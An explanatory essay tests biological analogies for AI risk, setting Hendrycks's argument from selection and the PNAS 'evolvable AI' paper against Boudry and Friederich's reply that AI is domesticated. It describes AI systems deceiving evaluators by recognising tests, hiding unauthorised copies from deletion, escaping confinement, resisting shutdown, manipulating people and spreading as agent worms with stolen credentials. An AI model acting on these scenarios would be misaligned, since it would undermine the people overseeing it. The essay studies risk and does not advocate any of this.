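# Comparing AI systems with viruses, bacteria and other living things: what it shows about AI risk and where it misleads

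## What is being compared, and how to judge a comparison

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often compare AI systems with living things. Some warn that a program might spread as a virus does, or get past its safeguards as bacteria get past antibiotics. Others reassure readers that people might breed AI systems to be obedient, as they did when they turned wolves into dogs. Evolutionary biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued since 2023 over which of these comparisons hold and what follows from them.

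A few people go further and call AI a living thing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an Indian newspaper article, Pandey describes it as "a new life form in its early stage". He lists five marks of life (a body controlled by a brain, identity and feelings, a need for energy, reproduction, and evolution) and says AI has or will have them all. He counts the internet as its body, electricity as its food, and bots that build better bots as its offspring.

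A second comparison is that an AI system, like a virus, could do great damage whether or not it has a mind. A virus can kill its host without having thoughts or wishes, and the comparison doesn't depend on whether either one is alive. An AI program would not need to want anything to carry out the attacks that the programmer Christine Lemmer-Webber predicted in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* (2026). The program would enter through an open-source software project with automated code review, use the passwords and keys it found there to reach other projects, and vary its technique from one attack to the next.

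### Bacteria, viruses and the definition of life

A bacterium is a single cell that feeds itself and divides. It has a metabolism, the chemical processes by which an organism takes in energy and matter and rebuilds itself. Koh and Ling (2013), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, discuss *Escherichia coli*, a common gut bacterium. A membrane and a wall separate it from its surroundings, and it lives mainly on glucose. In experiments it adapted to salt, food additives and antibiotics, with changes to its genome.

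A virus is much smaller and consists of genetic instructions in a protein coat. It has no metabolism and cannot copy itself. Once it is inside a cell, the cell's machinery follows those instructions and builds more viruses.

Biologists disagree about whether that counts as being alive. The biologist Patrick Forterre argues that it does, because a virus turns the cell it infects into a viral organism. The biochemist Daniel Koshland listed seven "pillars" of life, including a program, a boundary, a source of energy and the ability to regenerate, and a virus on its own lacks some of them. NASA defines life more briefly as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. Neither a virus nor an AI model meets that definition, because a virus evolves but does not sustain itself, and an AI model is not a chemical system.

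Removing that word, if it seems too narrow, still leaves two requirements. *From Text to Life* (Nisioti, Glanois and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on lifelike computer systems, explains that they belong to separate traditions. In one, researchers look for multiplication, variation and heredity. In the other, they look for a system that exchanges matter and energy with its environment and keeps itself going when disturbed. Many researchers think software cannot meet this second requirement.

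Pandey's list does badly by any of these standards. A bacterium has no brain and, as far as anyone knows, no feelings, so his first two criteria would exclude most living things. A body that extends over the whole internet has no boundary, and AI that generates its own power is decades away by his own account. Koh and Ling are more careful, but they also conclude that some software is alive. Combining Koshland's list with Forterre's idea, they count computer viruses as living things, some of them as much as bacteria. More than a hundred definitions of life are in print, so whether software qualifies depends a good deal on which one an author picks.

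The choice of a definition of life matters less for risk than it seems. The smallpox virus killed hundreds of millions of people, though it doesn't meet NASA's definition. But whether something is alive would matter if, as some theories hold, only a being that maintains itself can have goals of its own.

### The conditions for natural selection

Natural selection is the change in a population that follows when its members vary, pass their traits on, and leave different numbers of copies because of those traits. The American geneticist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions in 1970:

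- variation: the members of the population differ from one another;
- heredity: offspring resemble their parents in the traits that differ;
- differential reproduction: those traits affect how many offspring a member leaves.

Suppose one bacterium in 200 carries a mutation that protects it from a drug, and its daughter cells inherit the mutation. If protected cells leave twice as many offspring as the others while the drug is present, they become the majority after eight generations.

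Fitness is the expected number of copies or offspring that a variant leaves in a given environment. Each generation multiplies the ratio of protected to unprotected cells by the ratio of their fitnesses, which is 2 here. The ratio of cells starts at 1 to 199 and reaches 256 to 199 after eight generations, so protected cells become the majority without any cell trying to do anything.

The same conditions can be put to software. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, gives the example of a coding agent, that is, an AI model connected to tools and memory so that it can carry out tasks in many steps. Its operators let it copy itself in order to work on a large job in parallel. Each copy inherits its parent's instructions and working notes and can revise them, which supplies heredity and variation. The third condition is harder to establish. To show Darwinian evolution among agents in real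 use, Cadotte says, one would need evidence that the inherited differences affect which lineages leave descendants. (A lineage is a line of copies in which each inherits the changes made in the one before.)

### What in AI would be the organism?

Anyone who compares AI with a bacterium, a virus or a dog has to say what on the AI side corresponds to the animal or microbe. There are several candidates, and a comparison that works for one can fail for another.

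The first thing to compare with a virus is a model's weights, the file of numbers, fixed by training, that determines how the model responds. *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a computer virus spreads by copying itself, that AI models "are also just files", and that an advanced AI would therefore be equally hard to stamp out. Weights do resemble a virus particle in that they do nothing until some other machinery runs them. Nisioti and colleagues say that language models lie dormant until a program calls them. But a file of weights on a disk can't set its own copying in motion, as a virus does when it gets into a suitable cell. Koh and Ling are generous to computer viruses, but they refuse to call a text file on a server alive, because it cannot replicate and changes only when someone edits it. Weights on their own look more like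 the text file. Copies of weights are also exact, so any variation has to come from further training or editing.

An instance, one running copy of a model, is closer to a cell. It consumes electricity and computing time, and it can act. But instances are hard to count as organisms. The economist Andrew Lo and his colleague Chaoyi Zhao mention that in September 2026 OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem. Those agents could be counted as 10,000 organisms or as one organism with 10,000 parts.

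The choice can reverse a prediction. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) define the individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. In their model, an individual either uses all its resources to make more copies or uses some of them to help people. Occasionally a failure strikes every copy in a lineage at once, and people then restore copies, preferring those that helped. Their formulas can be illustrated with a case in which failures occur in 2% of training cycles, helping reduces the number of new copies in a normal cycle by 10%, people always recognise the helpers, and a lineage can also restore itself, but only one hundredth as well as people can restore it.

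If the copies act independently, the lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which about 19% of them help. The helpers bring the lineage through a failure, while the rest multiply in normal times. If all the copies in a lineage act as one, they can't divide the roles this way, because in any cycle either all of them help or none do. The fastest-growing lineage then never helps. Without the small capacity for self-repair, however, a lineage acting as one does best by always helping, since a single failure would otherwise end it. The share of helpers among independent copies barely changes, rising to 20%. So the same theory with the same penalties can favour a little help, none or constant help, depending on whether each copy or the whole lineage counts as the individual and, for a lineage acting as one, on whether it has a slight capacity for self-repair.

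A third candidate is the agent together with its memory, as in Cadotte's example. A copy then also inherits what its parent wrote down while working. Bacteria do not normally pass on lessons in this way and depend largely on mutations that arise whether or not they are useful. *Evolvable AI*, a 2026 paper by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher), considers systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use could all evolve. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research in Hungary, such systems could inherit acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for a lucky mutation. If that is right, the speed at which bacteria become resistant is a poor guide to how fast agents would change.

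One can also treat a company's line of models as the thing that evolves. A generation is then a cycle of training and release, which Lo and Zhao put at three months to a year, and people decide which model gets a successor. The nearest living counterpart is a breed of dog. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) goes up another level and treats the network's design as the thing that evolves. In that paper, the selective environment is human researchers, with their intuitions, benchmarks and peer review.

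The comparison can also be made within a single training run. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats a network's random starting weights as the variation, and training as the process that strengthens the patterns that reduce error. This is a kind of selection, but while bacteria keep mutating after every round of drugs, nothing adds new variation to what training has kept, so the cycle does not repeat.

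In one recent experiment, AI agents were the hosts and ideas were the organisms that infected them. Vassilis Papadopoulos and three colleagues bred short pieces of text that the agents passed on to one another, and called them "mind viruses". Some survived in shared files after the researchers wiped the agents' working memory, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* (2026). A brief warning in an agent's standing instructions made that agent almost immune.

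### When a likeness supports a prediction

An analogy, in the sense that matters for risk, is an inference that two things that share some features also share another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) generally classes such arguments as inductive, meaning the premises can support the conclusion more or less strongly but do not guarantee it.

In the 1960s, the British philosopher of science Mary Hesse worked out what makes an analogy's support for a prediction stronger or weaker. She sorted the features of the two things being compared into three groups. The positive analogy is the features they are known to share, the negative analogy is the features in which they are known to differ, and the neutral analogy is the features not yet known to belong to either group. Predictions come from the neutral analogy. Hesse also considered how the features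 within each thing are related. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) summarises her view as being that, in fruitful scientific analogies, the corresponding parts are similar and causal relations connect the parts within each thing.

Sound and light show why the causal relations matter. Both reflect, both bend on passing into a new material, and two beams of either can cancel each other out. Sound also needs a medium such as air, and nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light needs one too. They called it the ether but could not find it. The shared features were weak evidence that light had a medium, because they come from sound and light being waves rather than from the presence of a medium.

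A comparison supports a prediction only if the two things share the features that cause the predicted outcome. One example is the prediction that AI systems will become resistant to safeguards as bacteria become resistant to drugs. Bacteria become resistant because some cells survive a drug that kills the others, and they pass on the traits that protected them. Cell walls and glucose use generally have little to do with this process, so the prediction isn't weakened by AI systems' lack of cell walls or strengthened by the term "neural network". But if a safeguard leaves no survivors that can produce successors, the process can't occur and the comparison no longer supports the prediction, however lifelike the systems seem.

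Applying the test takes judgment. The philosopher Paul Bartha developed a detailed theory of how the features two things share are linked to the feature someone predicts. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme* objects that his criteria still depend on ambiguous words such as "causal", "relevant" and "essential". The objection is fair, because two people can agree that causes matter and disagree about what the causes are, particularly for AI systems that nobody has built yet.

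### Four uses of a biological comparison

Comparisons can have uses other than prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes using analogies to suggest ideas, their heuristic role, from using them to justify a conclusion. In the debate about AI, it helps to separate four uses, because each has to be judged by a different standard.

The most modest use of a comparison is illustration. Teachers explain electric current by comparing it to flowing water, and nobody takes this as evidence that wires can leak. Calling electricity a computer's "food" is similarly harmless, as long as nobody draws conclusions from it.

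Other comparisons prove that something is possible. A single counterexample, such as a virus, refutes the general claim that harm requires a mind. An article in Scientific American makes the same point about AI using a nuclear bomb. Since the bomb works as well as the virus, the argument does not depend on any special likeness between AI and viruses. It also does not show how likely the harm is. Ellis Cashmore, writing in Fair Observer, uses evolution in a similar way. Living things came to behave as if they wanted to survive, although evolution began with nothing that wanted anything. This removes an objection to the idea of self-preserving machines, but it does not show whether anyone will build them.

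An inference from likeness is a stronger claim, and Hesse's test applies to it in full. One example is the argument that AI models will spread like computer viruses because they are files. Files are easy to copy, but a virus spreads because it copies itself, and being a file does not give a model that ability. Critics who distrust analogies about AI in general mostly have this kind of inference in mind.

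The fourth use applies one theory to both cases. Newton argued that the same law of gravity applies to the Moon and an apple, not that the two resemble each other. The evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks applies evolutionary theory to AI in this way in Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), where he writes that evolution "doesn't require DNA, cells or even biological life". Müller and colleagues do the same, as does the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* welcomes their call for more evolutionary thinking about AI risk.

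Lewontin's conditions decide whether selection theory applies, so critics can't reject it just because a computer has no metabolism, and supporters can't defend it just because a network looks a little like a brain. Cashmore writes that today's AI systems do not reproduce freely, compete on their own for resources, or leave generations of modified descendants for selection to act on. This is the right kind of objection, though evidence is needed to decide whether he is correct.

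Even if AI systems meet the conditions, the details of the theory may have to change. Biological mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI system that designs its successor could make large changes on purpose. People will also decide, at least at first, which systems get computing power. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) therefore modifies the standard mathematics before applying it.

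The conditions also don't determine which traits will spread. Cadotte writes fitness as *w*(*z*, *E*), which depends on the inherited traits *z* and the environment *E*. Sheepdogs and gut bacteria both vary, inherit traits and reproduce unequally, but a sheepdog's environment includes a farmer who chooses which dogs have puppies.

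## The view that natural selection will make AI systems behave like pathogens and pests

The warning that AI systems will come to behave like pathogens and pests assumes that people won't fully control which systems spread. Farmers choose which sheepdogs breed, but they don't control which rats do, and the rats that avoid traps leave the most offspring.

Two versions of this warning have shaped the debate. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks based his 2023 version on competition between companies and between countries. In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) that draws on what biologists know about viruses, bacteria and livestock.

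### Hendrycks's argument from competition

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues roughly as follows:

1. AI systems vary, later systems resemble earlier ones, and some spread more than others. These are Lewontin's conditions, so natural selection will act on AI systems.
2. Competition weakens people's control over which systems spread, so natural selection may become the main force shaping them.
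3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. The most influential AI systems will therefore probably be selfish. If they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

Hendrycks expects variation because companies, armies and individual users will each adapt AI to their own purposes. His version of heredity, which he calls retention, is looser than the biological one because it only requires new systems to resemble earlier ones. He expects them to do so because developers reuse designs, data and training methods and imitate their rivals. One of his examples is web browsers, whose traits can spread to competing products without reproduction. People stopped using Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome.

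To justify this looser heredity, Hendrycks relies on an equation that George Price published in 1970. It gives the change in the average value of a trait *z* from one generation to the next:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* Δ*z*) / *w̄*

Here *w* is the number of copies that a member of the population leaves, and *w̄* is its average. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive when members with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term covers any change in the trait between an original and its copies, and neither term refers to genes.

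Suppose that 10% of the agents in use will break a rule when nobody is likely to notice, and that companies copy these agents 20% more often than other agents because these agents get more done. Selection alone raises their share to 11.8% in one round of copying. Developers can counter this by retraining the copies, which enters the equation through the second term. If retraining removes the habit from 15% of the copies that inherit it, the share stays at 10%. If it removes the habit from only 5%, the share climbs over many rounds towards 70%.

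Lewontin's conditions therefore establish that there is a pressure, but not that it will prevail. For that, Hendrycks needs his second premise, which in this example means that companies will retrain too little. He gives several reasons to expect this. Managers who check an AI system's work for months without finding an error will stop checking, because checks cost money. A company that tells its agents not to get caught breaking the law gives them more options than a rival that tells them not to break it. Military commanders may hand weapons to AI systems despite a 10% chance of losing control of them, if they are sure to lose the war otherwise. And once AI systems design their successors, a generation could last minutes, leaving people little time to inspect each one.

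Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could read. AlphaZero, developed in the 2010s, taught itself chess by playing against itself. It was stronger and could learn other games, but its decisions were harder to explain. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had neither planned nor predicted. This history supports the claim that developers will give up a property they value, in this case transparency, for performance. It isn't evidence that AI systems have become more selfish, although selfishness would be harder to notice in a system that nobody can read.

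### What Hendrycks means by selfish

Hendrycks defines selfish behaviour as behaviour that helps an organism or a system to propagate its own information, often at the expense of others. An animal can be selfish in this sense without bad intentions or any knowledge of genes. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers are then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made a lion kind to all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, infects an ant and makes it climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat the ant.

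Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to two imagined AI systems. One is easy to switch off, while the other is so involved in its owner's daily business that switching it off would be disruptive. The owner is more likely to keep the second system, so it lasts and gets copied, whether or not it has a goal of surviving. He expects systems to spread for similar reasons if they merely look useful, or if they gain influence over the people who use them.

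However, Hendrycks defines selfishness very broadly. He counts an AI system as selfish if it takes over a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human. Spreadsheet software that replaced bookkeepers would meet this definition. It is easy to show that markets favour software that is selfish in this sense, but most such software is fairly harmless. A catastrophe would require more specific traits, such as deceiving people and resisting shutdown.

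Hendrycks gives a separate reason to expect deception, which is that developers can only penalise the bad behaviour they see. Volkswagen installed software that made its engines run cleanly during American government emissions tests and pollute afterwards. An AI system that can recognise a test could pass it in the same way. Hendrycks adds that human societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, partly because aggressive people restrain themselves when others are watching. If that is right, screening would remove the systems that misbehave carelessly and keep those that misbehave only when they are unlikely to be caught.

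### An optimizer or an invasive species

Hendrycks distinguishes his view from an older account of AI risk, in which the danger comes from a powerful optimizer, a system that pursues one objective as far as it can. He contrasts the two in a table that includes these points:

| | AI as an optimizer | AI as life |
|---|---|---|
| What a dangerous system resembles | An idiot savant | A selfish organism or an invasive species |
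| Intent | It intends to disempower humanity | It can be selfish with or without intent |
| Which systems matter | The one in the leading laboratory | Many agents acting in the world |
| How the harm comes about | A fanatical optimizer destroys people | Evolutionary forces erode people's position |
| What different systems have in common | Instrumental convergence | Fitness convergence |
| Effect of imperfect alignment with human goals | Any amount leads to doom | Some amount is inevitable |
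| Remedy | One airtight solution | Many social and technical measures |

Instrumental convergence is the claim that capable planners with very different goals have the same reasons to stay running and gain resources. It is about reasoning, so it applies only to systems that plan. Fitness convergence is a claim about which systems survive competition. Hendrycks argues that if AI systems can alter their own values, those that value spreading above all else will gain ground on those with other values, and that the survivors will eventually have similar values, whatever their designers intended.

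The two accounts can lead to opposite predictions. In a standard thought experiment from the older one, an AI system takes over the world to make as many paperclips as possible. Hendrycks thinks such a system would do badly among competitors, because it would use its resources to make paperclips while others used theirs to grow. He also doubts that hoarding power is always an advantage, since an agent may spread better by giving up some of its resources to create other agents.

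Invasive species are the more useful half of Hendrycks's comparison for thinking about harm. European rabbits harmed native wildlife in Australia without intending to, because their eating and breeding left native animals with less food and shelter. Hendrycks fears that AI systems will gradually displace people in this way as they take over work and then decisions. But the rabbits could already feed themselves and breed when they arrived, so the comparison is strongest for AI systems that no longer depend on people.

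### Why natural cooperation might not extend to people

One objection is that natural selection has also produced a lot of cooperation. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives helping the queen reproduce. Hendrycks accepts this but argues that the mechanisms behind such cooperation would mostly lead AI systems to help one another rather than people.

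Reciprocity, the exchange of favours, works only while each side has something to offer. People, for example, cooperate with other people but rarely with ravens. Hendrycks thinks that AI systems about as capable as humans might have reason to trade with us, but that far more capable ones would gain little from it, so a good reputation among humans would also be of little use to them.

Animals also help relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out that selection favours this when *rb* > *c*, where *r* measures how closely the two animals are related, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. For full siblings *r* is ½, so selection favours giving up one offspring if the sibling has more than two extra as a result. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but correcting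 it doesn't change his conclusion.) Humans and AI systems aren't related, so *r* is zero and no benefit to humans would be large enough for selection to favour AI systems that help them. For two identical copies of an AI system *r* is 1, and selection would favour help whenever the recipient gained more than the helper lost.

Cooperation can also spread because cooperative groups outcompete less cooperative ones. Hendrycks argues, however, that a group of AI systems would have no reason to include people who slowed it down. Groups that cooperate internally can still be vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are to neighbouring troops.

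Another hope is that more intelligent AI systems would be more moral. Hendrycks says this assumes that reason can discover moral truths, that those truths are good for humans, and that AI systems would act on them. An AI system convinced that it should maximise total pleasure, for example, might replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

Much of this depends on AI systems becoming better than people at nearly everything. While they still need people to build chips and repair power stations, they have a reason to cooperate in return. Hendrycks considers prolonging that dependence, so that people and AI systems would need each other as corals and algae do. The coral shelters the algae, and the algae can pass it up to 90% of the organic material they make. But he expects selection to work against any dependence that people impose artificially, because systems that escaped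 it would be more efficient.

### Evolvable AI

In the PNAS paper, "evolvable AI" means systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. A chatbot that its developer updates every few months doesn't qualify on that basis alone, because it need not belong to a population in which variants reproduce at different rates.

Müller and colleagues distinguish two ways in which such systems could evolve. In their breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems reproduce. An engineer might have a program write a hundred versions of a prompt, score them, keep the best ten and vary those again. This population is domesticated, because the engineer chooses the scoring and can stop the process. In the ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes. If the program also chose the scoring, launched the winners on other machines and let them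 write their own successors, the engineer would no longer decide what spread, and the once domesticated population would have become feral.

The paper lists developments that could lead from one scenario to the other. Developers already use evolutionary methods to search for better prompts and models. Other examples are learning rules that improve themselves, agents that reward or deploy themselves, and AI systems that write code for robots and other software. Each can move part of the breeder's job from people to machines, though none is a feral population.

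Experiments with simple programs suggest what might happen in an open environment. The NESS (2026), a blog on science and scepticism, describes how researchers let programs mutate, reproduce and compete for computer resources. A well-known example is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. He started it with a short program that copied itself. Before long, even shorter programs appeared that had lost their copying instructions and used those of their neighbours. Ray had not designed these parasites, and they had nothing anyone would call intelligence.

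According to Müller and colleagues, selfish replication in open environments reliably produces cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. Ray's Tierra simulation is good evidence that parasitism can arise without design, but Ray gave his programs an environment where they could copy themselves easily and use their neighbours' code. How far the result applies to AI agents depends on whether their environment allows the same things.

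### Why the danger might come before human-level intelligence

Many warnings about AI concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at all cognitive tasks. Müller and colleagues think this threshold gets too much attention. They write that evolvable AI "might pose risks long before it would evolve to that point" (quoted in Boudry, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Quillette, 2026).

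The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* presents rabies as proof that an organism can manipulate another without superior intelligence. The virus has five genes and no nervous system. It travels along the nerves to the brain of a dog or a fox, where it can make the animal aggressive, and it also gets into the saliva, so a bite passes it on. The infected animal is far more complex than the virus, but its behaviour now helps the virus reproduce.

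Rabies shows that a manipulator doesn't have to be more intelligent than its victim, but it doesn't show how AI systems would acquire the ability to manipulate people. Viruses pass through enormous numbers of hosts, and variants that happen to change host behaviour in ways that help them spread become more common. No AI system has a comparable history of spreading from person to person, but it might not need one, because training on human writing could teach it how to deceive people before any evolution took place.

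The paper gives another reason to expect danger early, one that doesn't involve manipulation. It argues that because AI systems and people depend on some of the same resources, a system that replicates efficiently will sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive. The system doesn't need a hostile goal to do this, just as a weed doesn't need one to take water from a crop. The argument assumes that the system keeps multiplying faster than people can remove it.

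### Two ways in which AI could be worse than microbes

Müller and colleagues don't claim that AI systems are just like livestock or bacteria. Two of the differences they identify make them more worried.

In general, people have bred animals and plants for traits that don't affect human control over their reproduction. Breeding from the cows that give the most milk, for example, increases milk production in later generations but doesn't make the cows better at escaping. AI developers, however, select for cognitive ability. The skill that helps a system find an error in a customer's software could also help it find a weakness in the software that confines it, and a system that understands people better could be better at deceiving them. Developers who choose the system that scores highest on a test of ability may therefore also be choosing the one that is hardest to control.

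People could select for obedience at the same time, as long as they can measure it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that people can measure it well enough. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) restates their argument that people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their "phenotype", meaning their observable traits and behaviour. Such tests are poor at finding rare failures. If a system does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, but a million tasks in real use would produce about ten disasters. This part of the argument doesn't require the system to be deceptive. The claim about intelligence is less certain, because it depends on how closely ability and evasiveness go together in AI systems, which we can't learn from the history of cattle breeding.

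The comparison with bacteria concerns where new traits come from. A bacterium can acquire a working gene for antibiotic resistance from another bacterium, even a distantly related one, instead of waiting for the right mutation. The gene often travels on a small ring of DNA that passes between cells. Biologists call this horizontal gene transfer, and it is one reason resistance spreads so quickly in hospitals. But a bacterium takes up whatever DNA reaches it and can't look for the gene it needs. Antibiotics then kill the cells that didn't get a useful one.

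According to Open Forum's account of the PNAS paper, a language model could predict which functions it needs to survive and replicate, then find code that provides them and incorporate it. The internet already holds many ready-made programs. An agent could download one, test it in minutes and pass it on to its copies, whereas many bacteria would have to die before a useful gene became common in their population.

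This difference matters most for an agent's tools and instructions, which are code and text that can be added piece by piece. Adding an ability to a model's weights is much harder, because there is usually no separate block of numbers to copy from one model into another. An agent could quickly acquire a program for transferring files, but it couldn't become a much better planner in the same way.

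### The argument that imperfect control selects for escape

Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics and insects to pesticides, and the more of them the drug or spray kills, the greater the advantage of tolerating it. From this, Müller and colleagues draw their most general argument, that any attempt to control reproduction will, unless it is perfect, select most strongly for the traits that allow escape from it.

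If a company deletes every unauthorised copy of an agent that it can find, the remaining copies will be those that were hidden best or looked most like authorised software. If these make further copies and pass on whatever protected them, the next search will find fewer. Better searches would then increase the advantage of hiding. On this view, human control over the reproduction of AI systems should therefore be absolute.

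They fear that if control fails, the result could be what Szathmáry and the biologist John Maynard Smith called a major transition in evolution. Past examples include the shift from RNA to DNA as the store of genetic information and the origin of many-celled organisms from single cells. Only seven or eight have occurred in nearly four billion years. Szathmáry warns that in the next one AI could replace humans or at least dominate them. The PNAS paper describes signs of a transition in the growing scale and complexity of AI systems and in teams of agents that make it less clear what counts as a single AI. Brooks, writing in Open Forum, is not persuaded by these signs, because similar changes happen on a smaller scale in ordinary evolution. He does agree that a new realm of intelligent life would be a major transition.

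### Where the two versions differ

Hendrycks and the PNAS paper disagree about whether the dangerous kind of selection has already begun. Hendrycks sees little use in separating artificial from natural selection. He argues that companies under pressure choose the systems that keep them competitive rather than the ones they would choose if they were free to put safety first. On this view, he writes, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

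Müller and colleagues rely on the distinction that Hendrycks rejects. In their terms, a company that decides which model gets a successor is still a breeder, even under heavy pressure from rivals. They think breeding can go wrong too, and they cite Hendrycks in support. But their most serious warnings are about the ecosystem scenario, which they think is near. Boudry thinks they overstate how near it is, and they reply that evolvable systems "may just be at the first steps".

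The two versions therefore need different evidence. Hendrycks's would gain support if companies with looser safeguards kept taking customers from more careful ones, and lose support if buyers or governments reliably rewarded safe systems. He could be right even if no AI system ever escaped. The PNAS version requires systems to copy themselves without permission and pass on changes that help them spread, which a careless company's profits wouldn't show.

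Some cases will be hard to classify as either breeding or an ecosystem. Suppose that a company lets its agents launch copies of themselves, judge the results and keep the settings that worked best, while its staff can still switch everything off. The staff control whether reproduction continues, but not which variants reproduce. Hendrycks can treat such a company as one more competitor in the market. Müller and colleagues would have to decide how much of the selection people can hand over and still count as breeders. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call the distinction between breeding and ecosystem scenarios useful but say that regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it.

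## The view that AI systems are bred like livestock and do not evolve like wild microbes

Sheep and cattle have changed a great deal under selection, but people still control them. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich think AI systems are changing in much the same way. In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), they accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But they reject Hendrycks's claim that this makes selfish AI likely, because so much depends on who or what does the selecting.

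### Darwinian spaces

Boudry and Friederich take their framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In a 2009 book, he pointed out that populations can meet Lewontin's conditions to different degrees, and he compared populations along several dimensions. One dimension is how faithfully the members copy themselves. Another is how much an individual's success depends on its own traits rather than on luck. A third is whether small changes in traits usually make small differences to fitness, which allows a population to improve step by step.

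Populations in one region of this "Darwinian space" are textbook cases of natural selection, while populations elsewhere in it barely qualify. Most computer viruses, for instance, multiply at different rates but never mutate, so selection can favour one existing version over another but can't produce anything new. Empires grow or shrink partly because of their traits, but they have no clear moment of reproduction.

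AI development differs from textbook cases of evolution in several ways. When plant and animal cells copy their DNA, they generally make no more than one lasting mistake per ten billion letters, and these rare mistakes are a source of variation. Copies of an AI model's weights are normally exact, and Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear where the variation would come from. Developers can also replace a whole design at once, whereas organisms mostly change in small steps.

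AI companies borrow ideas from one another too, so a new model can inherit features from several companies' products. Boudry and Friederich think natural selection weakens when lineages mix in this way. That isn't very reassuring, because a population can change quickly even if it is a poor example of Darwinian evolution. Bacteria also exchange genes between lineages, and they become resistant to drugs faster as a result.

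Foresight is the dimension that matters most to Boudry and Friederich. In their view, the more intelligent planning directs a population's evolution, the less Darwinian that evolution is. Aircraft engineers, for example, use physics to predict which changes will help, so the variants they try aren't random. Foresight has a larger effect when people use it to choose which variants to keep. A breeder can produce a docile animal by breeding only from docile parents, even if the variation is random.

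Darwin arranged his argument in *On the Origin of Species* along a similar scale. He began with breeders who select deliberately, then turned to people who favour certain animals without planning to change the breed, and finally to nature, where nobody selects. His theory covers all three, but they don't necessarily produce the same traits.

### Domestication as control over reproduction

Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Domestication can be partial, as in house cats, most of which choose their own mates. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are still domesticated by this standard, because companies decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself.

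The philosophers mainly object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. When he shows that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions, the term includes breeding. When he says that natural selection tends to produce selfishness, he relies on what happens when nobody directs the breeding. Dogs meet the conditions just as lions do, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding.

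Boudry and Friederich expect something similar with AI, because the people who influence which systems spread mostly want docile ones. Buyers want software that does what they ask, companies want to keep those buyers, and regulators can require safety tests. According to Boudry, companies also retrain models that behave deceptively and select against that behaviour in later releases.

Hendrycks could answer that companies will favour agents that break rules if those agents get more done. Suppose again that companies copy rule-breaking agents 20% more often than the others. If people catch and delete one in six rule-breakers before they are copied, the two effects cancel, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. If people catch more than that, rule-breaking becomes less common. The pressure towards docility therefore depends on how often people notice bad behaviour.

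Competition doesn't always make products more dangerous. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, thanks to better engineering, regulation and accident investigations. Airlines also had a commercial reason to care about safety. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich make a similar argument about nuclear power, which has one of the lowest death rates per unit of energy, even counting accidents.

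These cases refute the claim that competition must erode safety. They are weaker evidence that AI will become safer, because a plane crash is obvious and passengers can avoid an airline they distrust. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than a reactor because it has many more uses and could fail in many more ways. Engineers also understand AI systems less well. Boudry and Friederich reply that these problems make AI harder to control but don't give selfish systems an advantage.

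On this view, domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Those systems would still count as domesticated as long as the army controlled their reproduction.

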